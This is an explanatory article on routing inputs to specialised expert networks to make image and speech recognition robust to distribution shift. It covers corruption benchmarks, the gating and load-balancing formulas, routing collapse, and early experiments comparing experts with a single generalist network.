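# Routing inputs to specialised experts to make AI perception robust to distribution shift

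## Distribution shift in machine perception and how it is measured

A perception model turns raw sensor data into a judgement, for example that a photograph contains a bus or that a recording contains the word "stop". Engineers train the model on labelled examples and usually test it on further examples from the same collection. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Fog, a dirty lens, a cheaper microphone or a new country can cause such a shift, which usually lowers accuracy. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) report in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* that adding random noise to ImageNet test images can almost triple a classifier's error.

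One proposed remedy for distribution shift is to train several models, or several parts of one model, each suited to some inputs. A router then selects which one processes each input. Evaluating this remedy requires being clear about what counts as a shift and how researchers measure it.

Most of the tests described here change P(X), the distribution of inputs X, but not P(Y|X), the distribution of the correct label Y for a given input, since fog changes how a bus looks but not its correct label. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from label shift, where P(X|Y) stays fixed and the classes become more or less common.

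### Parametric corruptions and natural shifts

A parametric corruption is a synthetic degradation produced by a known formula with an adjustable strength. Gaussian noise, for example, adds a random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In a photograph of a dog, a small σ makes the picture grainy, and a large σ hides the dog. For blur, the adjustable setting is the width, and for JPEG compression it is the quality. Because the experimenter has both the clean and corrupted versions of the same picture, any change in the model's answer must come from the corruption.

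A natural shift arises in the world and follows no known formula. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) studied such shifts using Google StreetView. They trained classifiers to sort shopfronts into 20 kinds of business, using 200,000 pictures from the United States, Canada and Mexico, and then changed one circumstance at a time. Pictures from an older camera raised the error of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, only from 27.2% to 28.6%, but pictures from France more than doubled it, to 56.7%. Adjusting the strength of an artificial corruption cannot reproduce this change of country.

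Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the images are unmodified and synthetic if a researcher has altered them to test robustness. The distinction matters for routing because parametric corruptions are named and produced by a known procedure. An engineer can therefore generate as much training data as a blur specialist needs, whereas data for a specialist in French shopfronts has to come from France.

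### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The usual test of parametric corruption is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by applying 15 corruption types to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each type comes at five severities, for 75 corrupted versions in all. The types fall into four groups:

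- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The weather is simulated. An algorithm draws a different fog cloud over each image, for instance.

Averaging raw error rates across these types would give too much influence to the harder ones, since fog often hides more of an object than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference model, the 2012 network AlexNet. If $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the share of images that model *f* misclassifies under corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

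$$CE^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, which does not mean that it gets 76.7% of corrupted images wrong. It means that its errors come to about 77% of AlexNet's, on an average that runs from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur. Some researchers skip the division. Saikia and colleagues normalise on the full ImageNet-C but not on their 100-class version, and call both results mCE, so a reader has to check the divisor before comparing two papers.

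A second version, relative mCE, subtracts each model's clean error from its corrupted errors before dividing, so it measures how much a model's error rises under corruption. On this measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. Most of ResNet-50's improvement over AlexNet on plain mCE came from being better at recognising images in general.

ImageNet-C is good at showing how accuracy declines as one known degradation gets stronger, but its severity scale is less trustworthy. Many papers on adapting models during use, including *WISE-ATTA* (2026), report only severity 5, while *SwordBench* (2026) leaves severity 5 out because the damage often hides the object altogether. Visible damage also doesn't predict difficulty very well. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on a set of corruptions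 with low, middle and high settings. On one question set, a severe loss of brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild glass blur, which a person would hardly mind, lowered it by 8.1.

ImageNet-C alone cannot show whether its simulated fog resembles real fog, and researchers disagree about whether gains on it carry over to natural conditions. Some smaller datasets contain road scenes in real weather. Saikia and colleagues use one called DAWN, which has 1,000 images of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms.

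### Test sets of natural and stylistic shift

Four other collections recur in the literature, and they measure quite different things.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test how models handle changes in image style. ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, holds 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang and colleagues, has 50 black-and-white images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They were collected by searching for "sketch of" each class name, with flipped and rotated copies added to classes that had too few images. Both sets test whether a model can recognise objects without their usual texture, and ImageNet-Sketch also removes colour. Neither measures robustness to a failing sensor or a wet road.

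ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs that a particular network got wrong. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded many pictures and removed those that their ResNet-50 classifiers recognised, along with any for which either classifier gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then picked clear, unambiguous images by hand. For dragonflies, the filter cut 81,413 pictures to 8,925, and the manual selection left 80. The researchers estimated human accuracy on the final 7,500 images at roughly 90%. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, scored about 2%, which suggests that different networks fail on many of the same images.

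But the way ImageNet-A's images were selected also distorts its scores. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images score near chance on ImageNet-A, while scores rise steeply with accuracy among models better than ResNet-50. A system built from ResNet-50 experts is therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to its routing, and its score doesn't estimate its accuracy in any real setting.

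Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, had crowd workers photograph household objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. Recognition models showed a 40–45% drop in performance on the shared classes. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that many of the scenes contain several objects, so a classifier given the whole picture must find the object as well as name it. This may account for some of the drop. ObjectNet's terms also forbid updating any model's parameters on its images. Taken literally, this rules out test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive.

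All of these sets remain in use. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a study of how to predict a classifier's mistakes, relies on ImageNet-C, -A and -R and holds ObjectNet back as a further check. But the early scores came from old networks. In *DINOv3* (2025), a simple classifier on top of a 7-billion-parameter vision model reaches 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet validation images, 91.1% on ImageNet-R, 86.9% on ImageNet-A, 79.0% on ObjectNet and 71.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. However, in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta against nine kinds of everyday change, including JPEG compression and brightness adjustment, and found them generally not robust.

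### Why clean accuracy belongs beside shifted accuracy

Taori and colleagues give a small example. One model scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones. Another scores 90% and 76%. The second wins on the shifted test, yet it loses 14 points where the first loses 5, and its one-point lead may owe everything to being a better classifier in general. To separate the two effects they define effective robustness:

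$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

Here $acc_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $acc_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, using a trend line fitted to 78 models that had no special robustness training. A positive ρ means that the model does better under shift than its standard accuracy predicts.

A method can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on shifted data. On a test that takes the worst frame from a short stretch of video, networks trained to resist deliberately crafted perturbations had an average ρ of 6.7 points. Yet the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 trained without this method. They had lost so much clean accuracy that the trend line predicted very low accuracy on the shifted frames. Accuracy on both the clean and shifted test sets therefore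 has to appear next to any derived score.

A model can also make the opposite trade-off, improving on corrupted images but getting worse on clean ones. In an experiment on 100 ImageNet classes, Saikia and colleagues added a penalty that smooths a network's early features. Mean error on corrupted images fell from 40.9% to 35.9%, but error on clean images rose from 11.8% to 14.8%. At those rates, the penalty lowers overall error only if more than three in eight images are corrupted, assuming the same mix of corruptions as in the test. Saikia and colleagues point out that most images in realistic settings are clean. They averaged the smoothed network's predictions with those of a second network tuned for low-frequency corruptions such as fog and poor contrast.

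This trade-off is much of the reason routing is attractive, since a router could in principle use the smoothed network only for noisy pictures. But a router that sends clean pictures to the wrong network increases the error rate on them, which was low to begin with.

### Seen corruptions, new severities and unseen types

Suppose some of a model's training images had Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and none had motion blur. A test with noise at σ = 0.1 uses a seen corruption, a test with noise at σ = 0.3 uses a seen corruption at a new severity, and a test with motion blur uses an unseen type of corruption.

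Scores on corruptions seen in training can greatly overstate a model's robustness. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six artificial distortions that almost never occur in web pictures, such as rebuilding an image as a mosaic of smaller pictures. A large model pretrained on web images scored 45.2% on the mosaics and 51.2% on a distortion that redraws the image in bent vertical lines. After fine-tuning on other images with the same six distortions, it scored 80.6% and 93.6%. Li and colleagues ran this experiment to show that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, and they warn against treating it as a method for making models robust. Training on one corruption may not help even with similar ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not generalise to other blurs. For this reason, they discourage training on the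 15 test types and supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning.

Whether a corruption counts as unseen depends on the model's training data. ImageNet-C was a fair test of unseen corruptions for models trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Li and colleagues show that LAION, a web-scale image collection, already contains noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures much like those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on LAION may therefore score well because it has seen similar corruptions before. A fair comparison between one model and several must give both sides the same exposure to these corruptions during training.

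When a corruption was seen in training, a suitable specialist exists and the router only has to select it. If the corruption is a known type at a new severity, the right specialist still exists but may perform poorly. If the type is unseen, no specialist is suitable, and the router will select one anyway unless its designer gave it a way to abstain.

### One model or several

Suppose an engineer has three models: one good on clean photographs, one on blurred ones and one on noisy ones. Does choosing among them for each picture work better than using a single model?

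One way to handle distribution shift is to train a specialist for each named condition and let a router choose among them. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention an early system of this kind by Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam, which assumes that its designers know the corruptions in advance. Another approach is to train one generalist on all the conditions together, without a router. A third keeps the router and several experts but does not assign conditions to them. *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with experts that develop during use, on a stream that mixes ImageNet-C, -R, -A and -Sketch with clean photographs.

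## How a router assigns an input to an expert

Some of the first routers dealt with differences between speakers. *The Meta-Pi Network* (Hampshire and Waibel, 1990) combined six speech recognisers, each trained on one Japanese announcer, to tell apart the sounds b, d and g. Another network received the same recording and set how much each recogniser contributed to the answer. The combined system recognised 98.4% of the test sounds from all six speakers, against 95.9% for a single network trained on all six. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) then showed that a router and its experts can learn together how to divide up a task, so nobody has to assign a speaker or condition to each expert beforehand. Later systems mostly keep the same basic formula.

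### The gating formula

Let $e_i(x)$ be the output of expert *i* for an input *x*, for instance a list of class probabilities. The router reads *x* and computes one score $s_i(x)$ for each of the *N* experts. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights $g_i(x)$, which are positive and add up to 1. The output of the whole system is the weighted sum

$$y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\, e_i(x), \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{\exp(s_i(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_j(x))}$$

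Suppose there are three experts, one each for clean, blurred and noisy photographs, and the router gives a picture of a truck the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. To turn these scores into weights, the router takes their exponentials, which are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and divides each by their total. The resulting weights are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

| Expert | Score | Weight | Bus | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
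| Clean | 2.0 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Blur | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Soft routing runs all three experts and averages their outputs, so the system labels the picture a truck. Top-1 routing runs only the clean expert, which has the highest score, and the system labels the picture a bus. Top-2 routing runs the clean and blur experts. If the designer rescales their weights to add up to 1, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the system again labels the picture a truck, with a probability of 0.57.

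Soft routing is right here, but it would not always be. The clean expert is almost undecided, while the other two are confident. The blur expert's confidence is useful evidence if the picture is slightly blurred. If the picture is sharp, the blur and noise experts are both working outside the conditions they were trained for, and their confidence may mean very little. Soft routing hedges against the router's uncertainty but requires running every expert. Top-1 routing takes less compute, but no other expert can offset a bad choice.

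### Training the router

The simplest way to train a router is on condition labels, as an ordinary classifier whose classes are "clean", "blurred" and "noisy". Designers who know the corruptions in advance, as Dodge and Karam assumed, can apply them to the training images themselves, so they don't have to label the images by hand.

Hampshire and Waibel, in *Connectionist Architectures for Multi-Speaker Phoneme Recognition*, tried the equivalent for speech. They trained a router to identify the speaker and used its outputs to weight the six speakers' recognisers. This system scored 98.3%, practically the same as Meta-Pi, whose router never received speaker labels. They could train the router and each recogniser separately, but the system's main disadvantage was that it had no explicit way of handling a new speaker.

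Comparing the two routed systems with the 95.9% baseline overstates their advantage, because the baseline was a single network with 6,233 connections and the routed systems had 144,000. Each of their six recognisers was a group of three networks trained with different loss functions. One such group, trained on all six speakers and combined by simple averaging, scored 97.1% without a router. The speaker-specific experts and the router together can therefore account for little more than a percentage point of the improvement, and the routed systems were still nearly eight times larger than the group of three.

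A condition label also may not identify the expert that will do best. A faintly blurred picture may suit the clean expert better than one trained on heavy blur. The engineer can instead run every expert on labelled pictures that none of them trained on, work out which weights would have given the lowest loss for each picture, and train the router to predict those weights from the picture. Held-out pictures are necessary because an expert may have memorised its own training examples, which would make it look more reliable than it is.

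For a single picture, the best weights always give all the weight to one expert. The system's probability for "truck" is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.80, so it is highest when the blur expert, which gives 0.90, has all the weight. To get blended targets, the engineer has to find one set of weights that works best across a group of pictures, such as all those with the same corruption at the same strength. Choosing weights this way requires held-out pictures that resemble the conditions of use, but it requires no condition names if the engineer scores pictures one by one.

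Joint training needs neither condition labels nor precomputed weights. The router and the experts all change together to reduce the error of the final output, which is called the task loss. The router's share of this follows from differentiating the gating formula:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_i} = g_i\,(e_i - y)$$

Raising an expert's score moves the output towards that expert's answer, in proportion to the weight the expert already has. For the truck picture, a small increase in the blur expert's score raises the probability of "truck" by about 0.074 per unit of score. The noise expert's answer is nearly as good, but its rate is only 0.020 because its weight is 0.10. The clean expert's rate is −0.095. Training on this picture therefore raises the blur and noise experts' scores and lowers the clean expert's.

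Meta-Pi trained its router on the task loss, but its experts had already been trained on one speaker each. The router's choices did not match the speakers very well. It grouped them by gender, using broad features of the frequency spectrum, and relied on a single speaker's recogniser for fewer than 30% of utterances. It never used the recogniser trained on one of the men, labelled MHT, yet the system still recognised 99.8% of his test sounds by blending the other men's recognisers. MHT's speech was in the router's training data, so this result doesn't show that the system could handle a new speaker, although Hampshire and Waibel took it as a promising sign.

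Jacobs and colleagues went further and let the experts find their own division of the task. They found that the choice of loss function matters a great deal. Write *d* for the correct output. The obvious loss is the squared error of the blend, $\|d - \sum_i g_i e_i\|^2$. Under this loss each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave, so the experts become dependent on one another and many of them take part in every case. Jacobs and colleagues wanted competition instead, and used

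$$E = -\log \sum_i g_i \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|d - e_i\|^2\right)$$

Here each expert has to produce the whole answer by itself, and the expert whose output is already closest to the correct answer learns fastest. If two experts have equal weights and their outputs lie at distances 2 and 3 from the correct answer, the loss gradient has magnitude 1.85 for the closer expert's output and 0.23 for the other's. If the loss were the weighted average of the experts' squared errors, the magnitudes would be 2 and 3, so the worse expert's output would move towards the answer faster and the two experts would grow more alike.

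In one experiment, a router and its experts learned to classify four vowels spoken by 50 people and were tested on 25 other speakers. Each expert could draw only one straight boundary between classes. At first the router weighted all experts equally, and they all moved towards the same compromise boundary. Then small differences between them grew, and in one run a single expert handled one pair of similar vowels while two others shared the second pair. The mixtures of experts reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size. Every system was 90% accurate on the new speakers, so the mixtures learned faster but were no more robust.

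### Why joint training can collapse

In all of those vowel runs, the router eventually gave almost no weight to all but two or three experts, whether it started with four or eight. This was harmless because two or three boundaries were enough for the task. In routing collapse, the harmful version, the router sends nearly all inputs to one or a few experts although the task could use more, so in the extreme case a large model has only the effective capacity of a small one.

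*Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a router comes to favour some experts. Random starting values and a random first batch give these experts slightly higher weights before any learning has happened. They then get larger updates, improve sooner and attract still more inputs. Top-k routing strengthens this effect. An expert outside the top k contributes nothing to the output, so the task loss from that input changes neither the expert nor the router's weights for it (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026, *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*).

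With soft routing no weight reaches zero, but a neglected expert can take a very long time to recover. The derivative above contains the factor $g_i$, so an expert with a tiny weight gets a tiny change in score. Softmax shrinks the effect further, because a change in score barely moves a weight that is close to zero. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) show in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that, with two experts and a constant advantage for the neglected one, recovery time grows roughly as one over the starting weight. By their formula, an expert that starts at 0.1% needs about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. With more experts recovery can be much quicker, growing only with the logarithm of one over the starting weight, but this depends on the other experts' weights and errors.

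A proof for a simplified model with soft routing and a single target shows that every expert keeps some weight in the long run, as long as the experts continue to learn. Collapse in that setting is therefore long-lasting but temporary. The proof doesn't cover top-k routing, where an unselected expert gets no signal.

Xu and colleagues then measured how quickly a neglected expert recovers in a small language model with eight experts in each layer and top-2 routing. They pushed one expert's average weight down to between 0.5% and 4%, then trained for another 1,024 steps without load balancing. The expert took 796 steps on average to get back to 5%, counting runs that never got there as 1,024. They repeated the runs without one part of the router's training signal, the difference between the neglected expert and its strongest rival on the kind of text where the neglected expert had been used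 most. Recovery then took 44 steps longer. Having its own kind of input seems to help an expert recover, though only modestly.

Another feedback loop can arise if the router reads features that the rest of the network computes, as it usually does in large models. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026), a study of time-series models, shows mathematically that training reshapes these features to favour the dominant expert, which makes that expert more dominant still. Giving the router the raw input breaks this loop, but does not prevent collapse if one expert is better on every input. For several experts to stay in use, each must be better than the others on some inputs. Specialists trained beforehand on separate corruptions should meet this condition from the start, which is a practical reason to train them before the router.

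### Load balancing

The usual defence against collapse is a second loss that penalises uneven use. Fan and colleagues use a common version for their experts that adapt during use:

$$L_{balance} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i P_i$$

$F_i$ is the fraction of the batch that goes to expert *i* under top-1 routing, and $P_i$ is the average weight the router gives that expert over the batch. With three experts used evenly, every $F_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/3, and the loss is 3 × 3 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 1.0. If every input goes to the first expert, F = (1, 0, 0). With average weights of P = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the loss is then 3 × 0.9 = 2.7.

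The formula needs both $F_i$ and $P_i$. $F_i$ is a count, which does not change smoothly when the router's scores change, so training cannot use its gradient. $P_i$ does change smoothly, so training on the product of the two lowers an expert's average weight in proportion to how many inputs it is receiving.

Fan and colleagues describe 1 as the minimum loss, but the loss can go slightly lower. Suppose a router with two experts gives each of two pictures weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and gives a third picture weights of 0 and 1. Then F = (2/3, 1/3), P = (0.34, 0.66) and the loss is 0.89. A value near 1 suggests, but does not prove, that the router uses the experts evenly.

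Even use of the experts does not guarantee good routing. A router that scattered pictures at random would score about 1.0, and so would one that sent every picture to the right specialist with full confidence, provided the batch held equal numbers of each kind. If 80% of the pictures were clean, 10% blurred and 10% noisy, that second router would score 3 × (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.98, and the penalty would push it to send clean pictures to the wrong experts. An engineer can avoid this by balancing the conditions in the training data or by keeping the penalty small.

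A balancing loss may also fail to prevent collapse. Pavlitska and colleagues put eight experts into a ResNet-18 image classifier and trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They took their balancing loss from the Switch Transformer, a language model, as Fan and colleagues did. Most pictures still went to very few experts, and under ordinary training at least one expert alone did as well as the whole mixture. An entropy loss, which rewards an even spread of the average weights across experts, worked better. More experts stayed active, and none of them matched the full system alone. Even so, none of these mixtures was clearly more accurate than a plain ResNet-18 under ordinary training.

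Recent work on language models found that a balancing loss makes the vectors a router uses to represent experts more alike. The router stores one vector per expert and scores an input by how well it lines up with each vector. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models of a billion parameters that differed only in how they balanced the load. One used a balancing loss. The other added a small bias to each expert's score when selecting experts, raising the bias for underused experts and lowering it for overused ones, so that no balancing gradient reached the router. In the three layers they measured, the average cosine similarity between the expert vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.57 to 0.63 with the balancing loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the biases. The loss adjusts every expert's vector for every input, including inputs the expert never processes, and this makes the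 vectors more similar. Ahrac and colleagues argue that the router then has less information for telling the experts apart.

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove that, in a simplified model, a balancing loss makes the router disregard whatever all the inputs in a batch have in common. They suggest this is why language models balanced over small batches have been found to lose their specialisation by topic, since a small batch may contain only a few topics. The same argument should apply to camera images. If a batch comes from one foggy drive, balancing within that batch would train the router to ignore fog. Mixing conditions within each batch should reduce the problem, although the paper does not test images.

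### Whole images and patches

In the examples so far, each expert is a complete model and the router makes one decision per image. Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, put the experts inside a single model. Their V-MoE builds on the vision transformer, which cuts an image into a grid of square patches and represents each patch as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, in each of which an attention layer exchanges information between patches and then a small network processes every patch separately.

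V-MoE replaces this small network in some of the blocks with a router and, typically, 32 experts of the same shape. The router sends each patch to the one or two experts with the highest scores for it. In a street photograph, a patch of sky and a patch of a bus's wheel may go to different experts in the same layer. The next layer that has experts routes each patch again.

The router multiplies the patch vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a little random noise, applies softmax, and sets all but the k largest weights to zero. If softmax came after the selection, top-1 routing would always give the chosen expert a weight of exactly 1, and the router would get no gradient from the task loss. Fan and colleagues solve the same problem by multiplying the chosen expert's output by the ratio of the expert's weight to a frozen copy of that weight. The ratio is 1, so the output is unchanged,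 but the gradient can still reach the router.

V-MoE also limits how many patches each expert processes per batch. For *N* images with *P* patches each, *k* choices per patch and *E* experts, the limit is *kNPC/E*, where *C* sets the amount of slack. With 64 images of 100 patches, top-2 routing, 32 experts and the default *C* of 1.05, each expert takes at most 420 patches. Patches over the limit skip that expert, but a bypass connection still carries their vectors to the next layer. How the model processes an image can therefore depend on which other images are in its batch.

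The two arrangements have different costs. With three whole-model experts, the device must store three models whichever routing it uses. Soft routing runs all three for each picture, and top-1 routing runs one plus the router. If conditions change slowly, as weather does, a device with top-1 routing could keep only the current expert in fast memory and load another when needed. That would hardly work for V-MoE, because the patches of a single picture call on many experts at once. Its stored size grows with the total number of experts, while its computation depends mostly on how many each patch uses. Riquelme and colleagues compared it with ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer without experts:

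| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (thousand exaFLOPs) | ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14, no experts | 0.66 | 4.27 | 88.08% |
| V-MoE-L/16 | 3.4 | 2.17 | 87.41% |
| V-MoE-H/14 | 7.2 | 5.79 | 88.36% |

V-MoE-H/14 has 11 times as many parameters as the model without experts but took only 36% more computation to train. The smaller V-MoE-L/16 has five times as many parameters as the model without experts and took half as much computation. The larger version improved ImageNet accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points. On the web images used for pretraining, it raised the share of top predictions that were correct from 56.7% to 60.6%. The extra parameters may be worthwhile in a data centre with plenty of memory, but they are less obviously so in a car or a phone, where memory is often a tighter limit than computation.

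A router inside a transformer can choose one expert for the whole image rather than routing each patch separately. Fan and colleagues do this at each routed layer, basing the choice on the average of all the patch vectors. Each expert consists only of adjustments to the scale and offset settings of a normalisation layer, added to the pretrained settings that all images share, so storing more experts takes little extra memory. Choosing once per image seems well suited to sensor noise or a change of camera, which affect the whole picture. With a raindrop on the lens, a patch-level router could in principle treat the affected patches differently from the rest.

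### What the experts in sparse layers learn

Riquelme and colleagues built V-MoE to reduce the compute that large models need, and much of the later work on sparse layers has the same aim. Neither the task loss nor the balancing loss explicitly trains an expert to specialise in fog or blur. Even the efficiency gains have been harder to achieve in vision than in language. According to *MoE-ViE* (2026), a more recent sparse model for images and video, earlier vision encoders with experts had not matched the best encoders without experts.

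Studies of language models suggest that experts trained this way rarely match categories that people would name. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that when different models answered the same mathematics question, the experts they used overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. *RouterInterp* (2026) favours the hypothesis that each expert covers a scattered collection of narrow features from many domains, rather than a single coherent domain. An image expert like this might handle wire fences, dog fur and patches of grey sky. These findings are not direct evidence about images, but they are a reason not to assume that a sparse vision model contains a specialist for each corruption.

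Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute the pattern to the router's simplicity. The router only multiplies a vector by a matrix, so inputs with similar vectors must get similar scores. It can therefore separate foggy pictures from clear ones only if their vectors still reflect that difference. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, had already found in their vowel experiments that the router's input strongly influenced how the experts divided the task.

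The router's position in the network affects what it can detect. Riquelme and colleagues often placed their experts in the last few blocks, which reduced communication between processors and usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Pavlitska and colleagues also got their best results from a single expert layer near the end of the network. But a good classifier tends to discard differences that do not affect the label, such as fog. A router near the end may therefore receive little information about fog, so a designer who wants experts for particular conditions has reason to give the router the raw image or the output of the early layers.

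## The case for one expert per known condition

Two claims support training a specialist for each known condition and letting a router choose among them. First, different conditions favour different features, so a single network trained on all of them has to make compromises that a specialist avoids. Second, the router only has to recognise the condition of a picture, which is often easier than recognising the object in it.

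### Conflicting features

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on pictures that kept only the lowest or only the highest frequencies. The low-frequency pictures looked like blobs of colour, yet accuracy could exceed 30%. In the high-frequency pictures a person could see almost nothing, yet accuracy could exceed 50%. A network can therefore use either kind of feature, and the kind it relies on affects which corruptions will harm its accuracy.

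Natural pictures have relatively little energy at high frequencies, so random noise easily hides their fine detail. Fog and poor contrast mostly alter the low frequencies. A network trained on noisy pictures learns to ignore fine detail and rely on lower frequencies, which helps with noise and many kinds of blur but hurts with fog and poor contrast. Yin and colleagues checked this explanation by adding noise from a narrow band of frequencies to pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With noise only at the lowest frequencies, an ordinary network made less than half as many errors as one trained on Gaussian noise, but the noise-trained network did much better with noise at high frequencies.

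Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as ImageNet-C-style fog, expecting that it might help with fog. Instead, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Evidently, matching the frequency profile is not enough, and a fog specialist needs to train on pictures with the fog itself.

The same conflict appears in data from real roads. In *AW-MoE*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a system that detects cars from laser and radar data and fine-tuned it on one kind of weather at a time. Each version improved in its own weather and got worse in others.

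These results show that a specialist loses accuracy on other conditions, but not that a generalist trained on every condition must lose accuracy too. A large enough network could learn to detect noise in its early layers and rely on different features when noise is present. Yin and colleagues themselves recommended more varied training for a single network, and one such method improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions they tried. The case for specialists therefore depends on direct comparisons with a generalist.

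### Recognising the condition

Noise shows up as variation between neighbouring pixels anywhere in a picture, so a router can detect it without identifying what the picture shows. But the router may need its input in a form that makes such cues easier to find. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) trained a small three-layer network to identify the type of corruption in a picture. Given the raw pixels, the network was right 6.3% of the time on ImageNet-C, about as often as random guessing among the 15 types. Given the strength of each frequency in the picture instead, it was right 65.9% of the time on ImageNet-C and 49.2% on the CIFAR-10 version of the test.

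Those figures are well below what "easy" would suggest. They may also understate how well such a network would route inputs when there are fewer experts than conditions, because confusing Gaussian noise with shot noise would do little harm if one expert handled both.

The router's accuracy also depends on which sensor it uses. Lin and colleagues trained a small classifier to sort camera images into seven kinds of weather, and it was right 99.0% of the time. A router that used laser data was right 71.3% of the time and recognised only 2.1% of light snow examples. Their detector therefore uses the camera to choose the expert, although the experts work from laser and radar data. The 99.0% figure calls for some caution because the dataset has only 58 driving sequences, or about eight for each kind of weather, so a classifier could learn the look of particular drives along with the weather.

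### The founding experiment

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, compared experts with a generalist on noisy and blurred pictures. They made three experts from VGG16, an image network of about 135 million parameters pretrained on ImageNet. They trained the first on clean pictures, then trained one copy of it on Gaussian noise and another on Gaussian blur. The noise had a standard deviation between 0 and 100, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and the blur had a standard deviation between 0 and 10 pixels. Half of each batch for the noise and blur experts stayed clean so that they would still work on ordinary photographs. The generalist was a single VGG16 trained on a mix of half clean, a quarter noisy and a quarter blurred pictures.

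To train the router, which they call a gating network, Dodge and Karam first found the best three weights for each group of held-out pictures with the same distortion type *d* and level *v*:

$$\min_{w} \; -\sum_{x \in I_{d,v}} \log \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, p_i(x), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i = 1$$

Here $I_{d,v}$ is the group of pictures, $p_i(x)$ is the probability that expert *i* gives to the correct class, and no weight is negative. Each group shares one set of weights because weights found separately for each picture varied so much between pictures with the same distortion that they were hard for the gate to predict. The gate was a network of seven convolutional layers with 98,500 parameters, less than a thousandth the size of one expert. It learned to predict the group's weights from the picture alone, so nobody has to tell it the type or level of distortion when it is in use.

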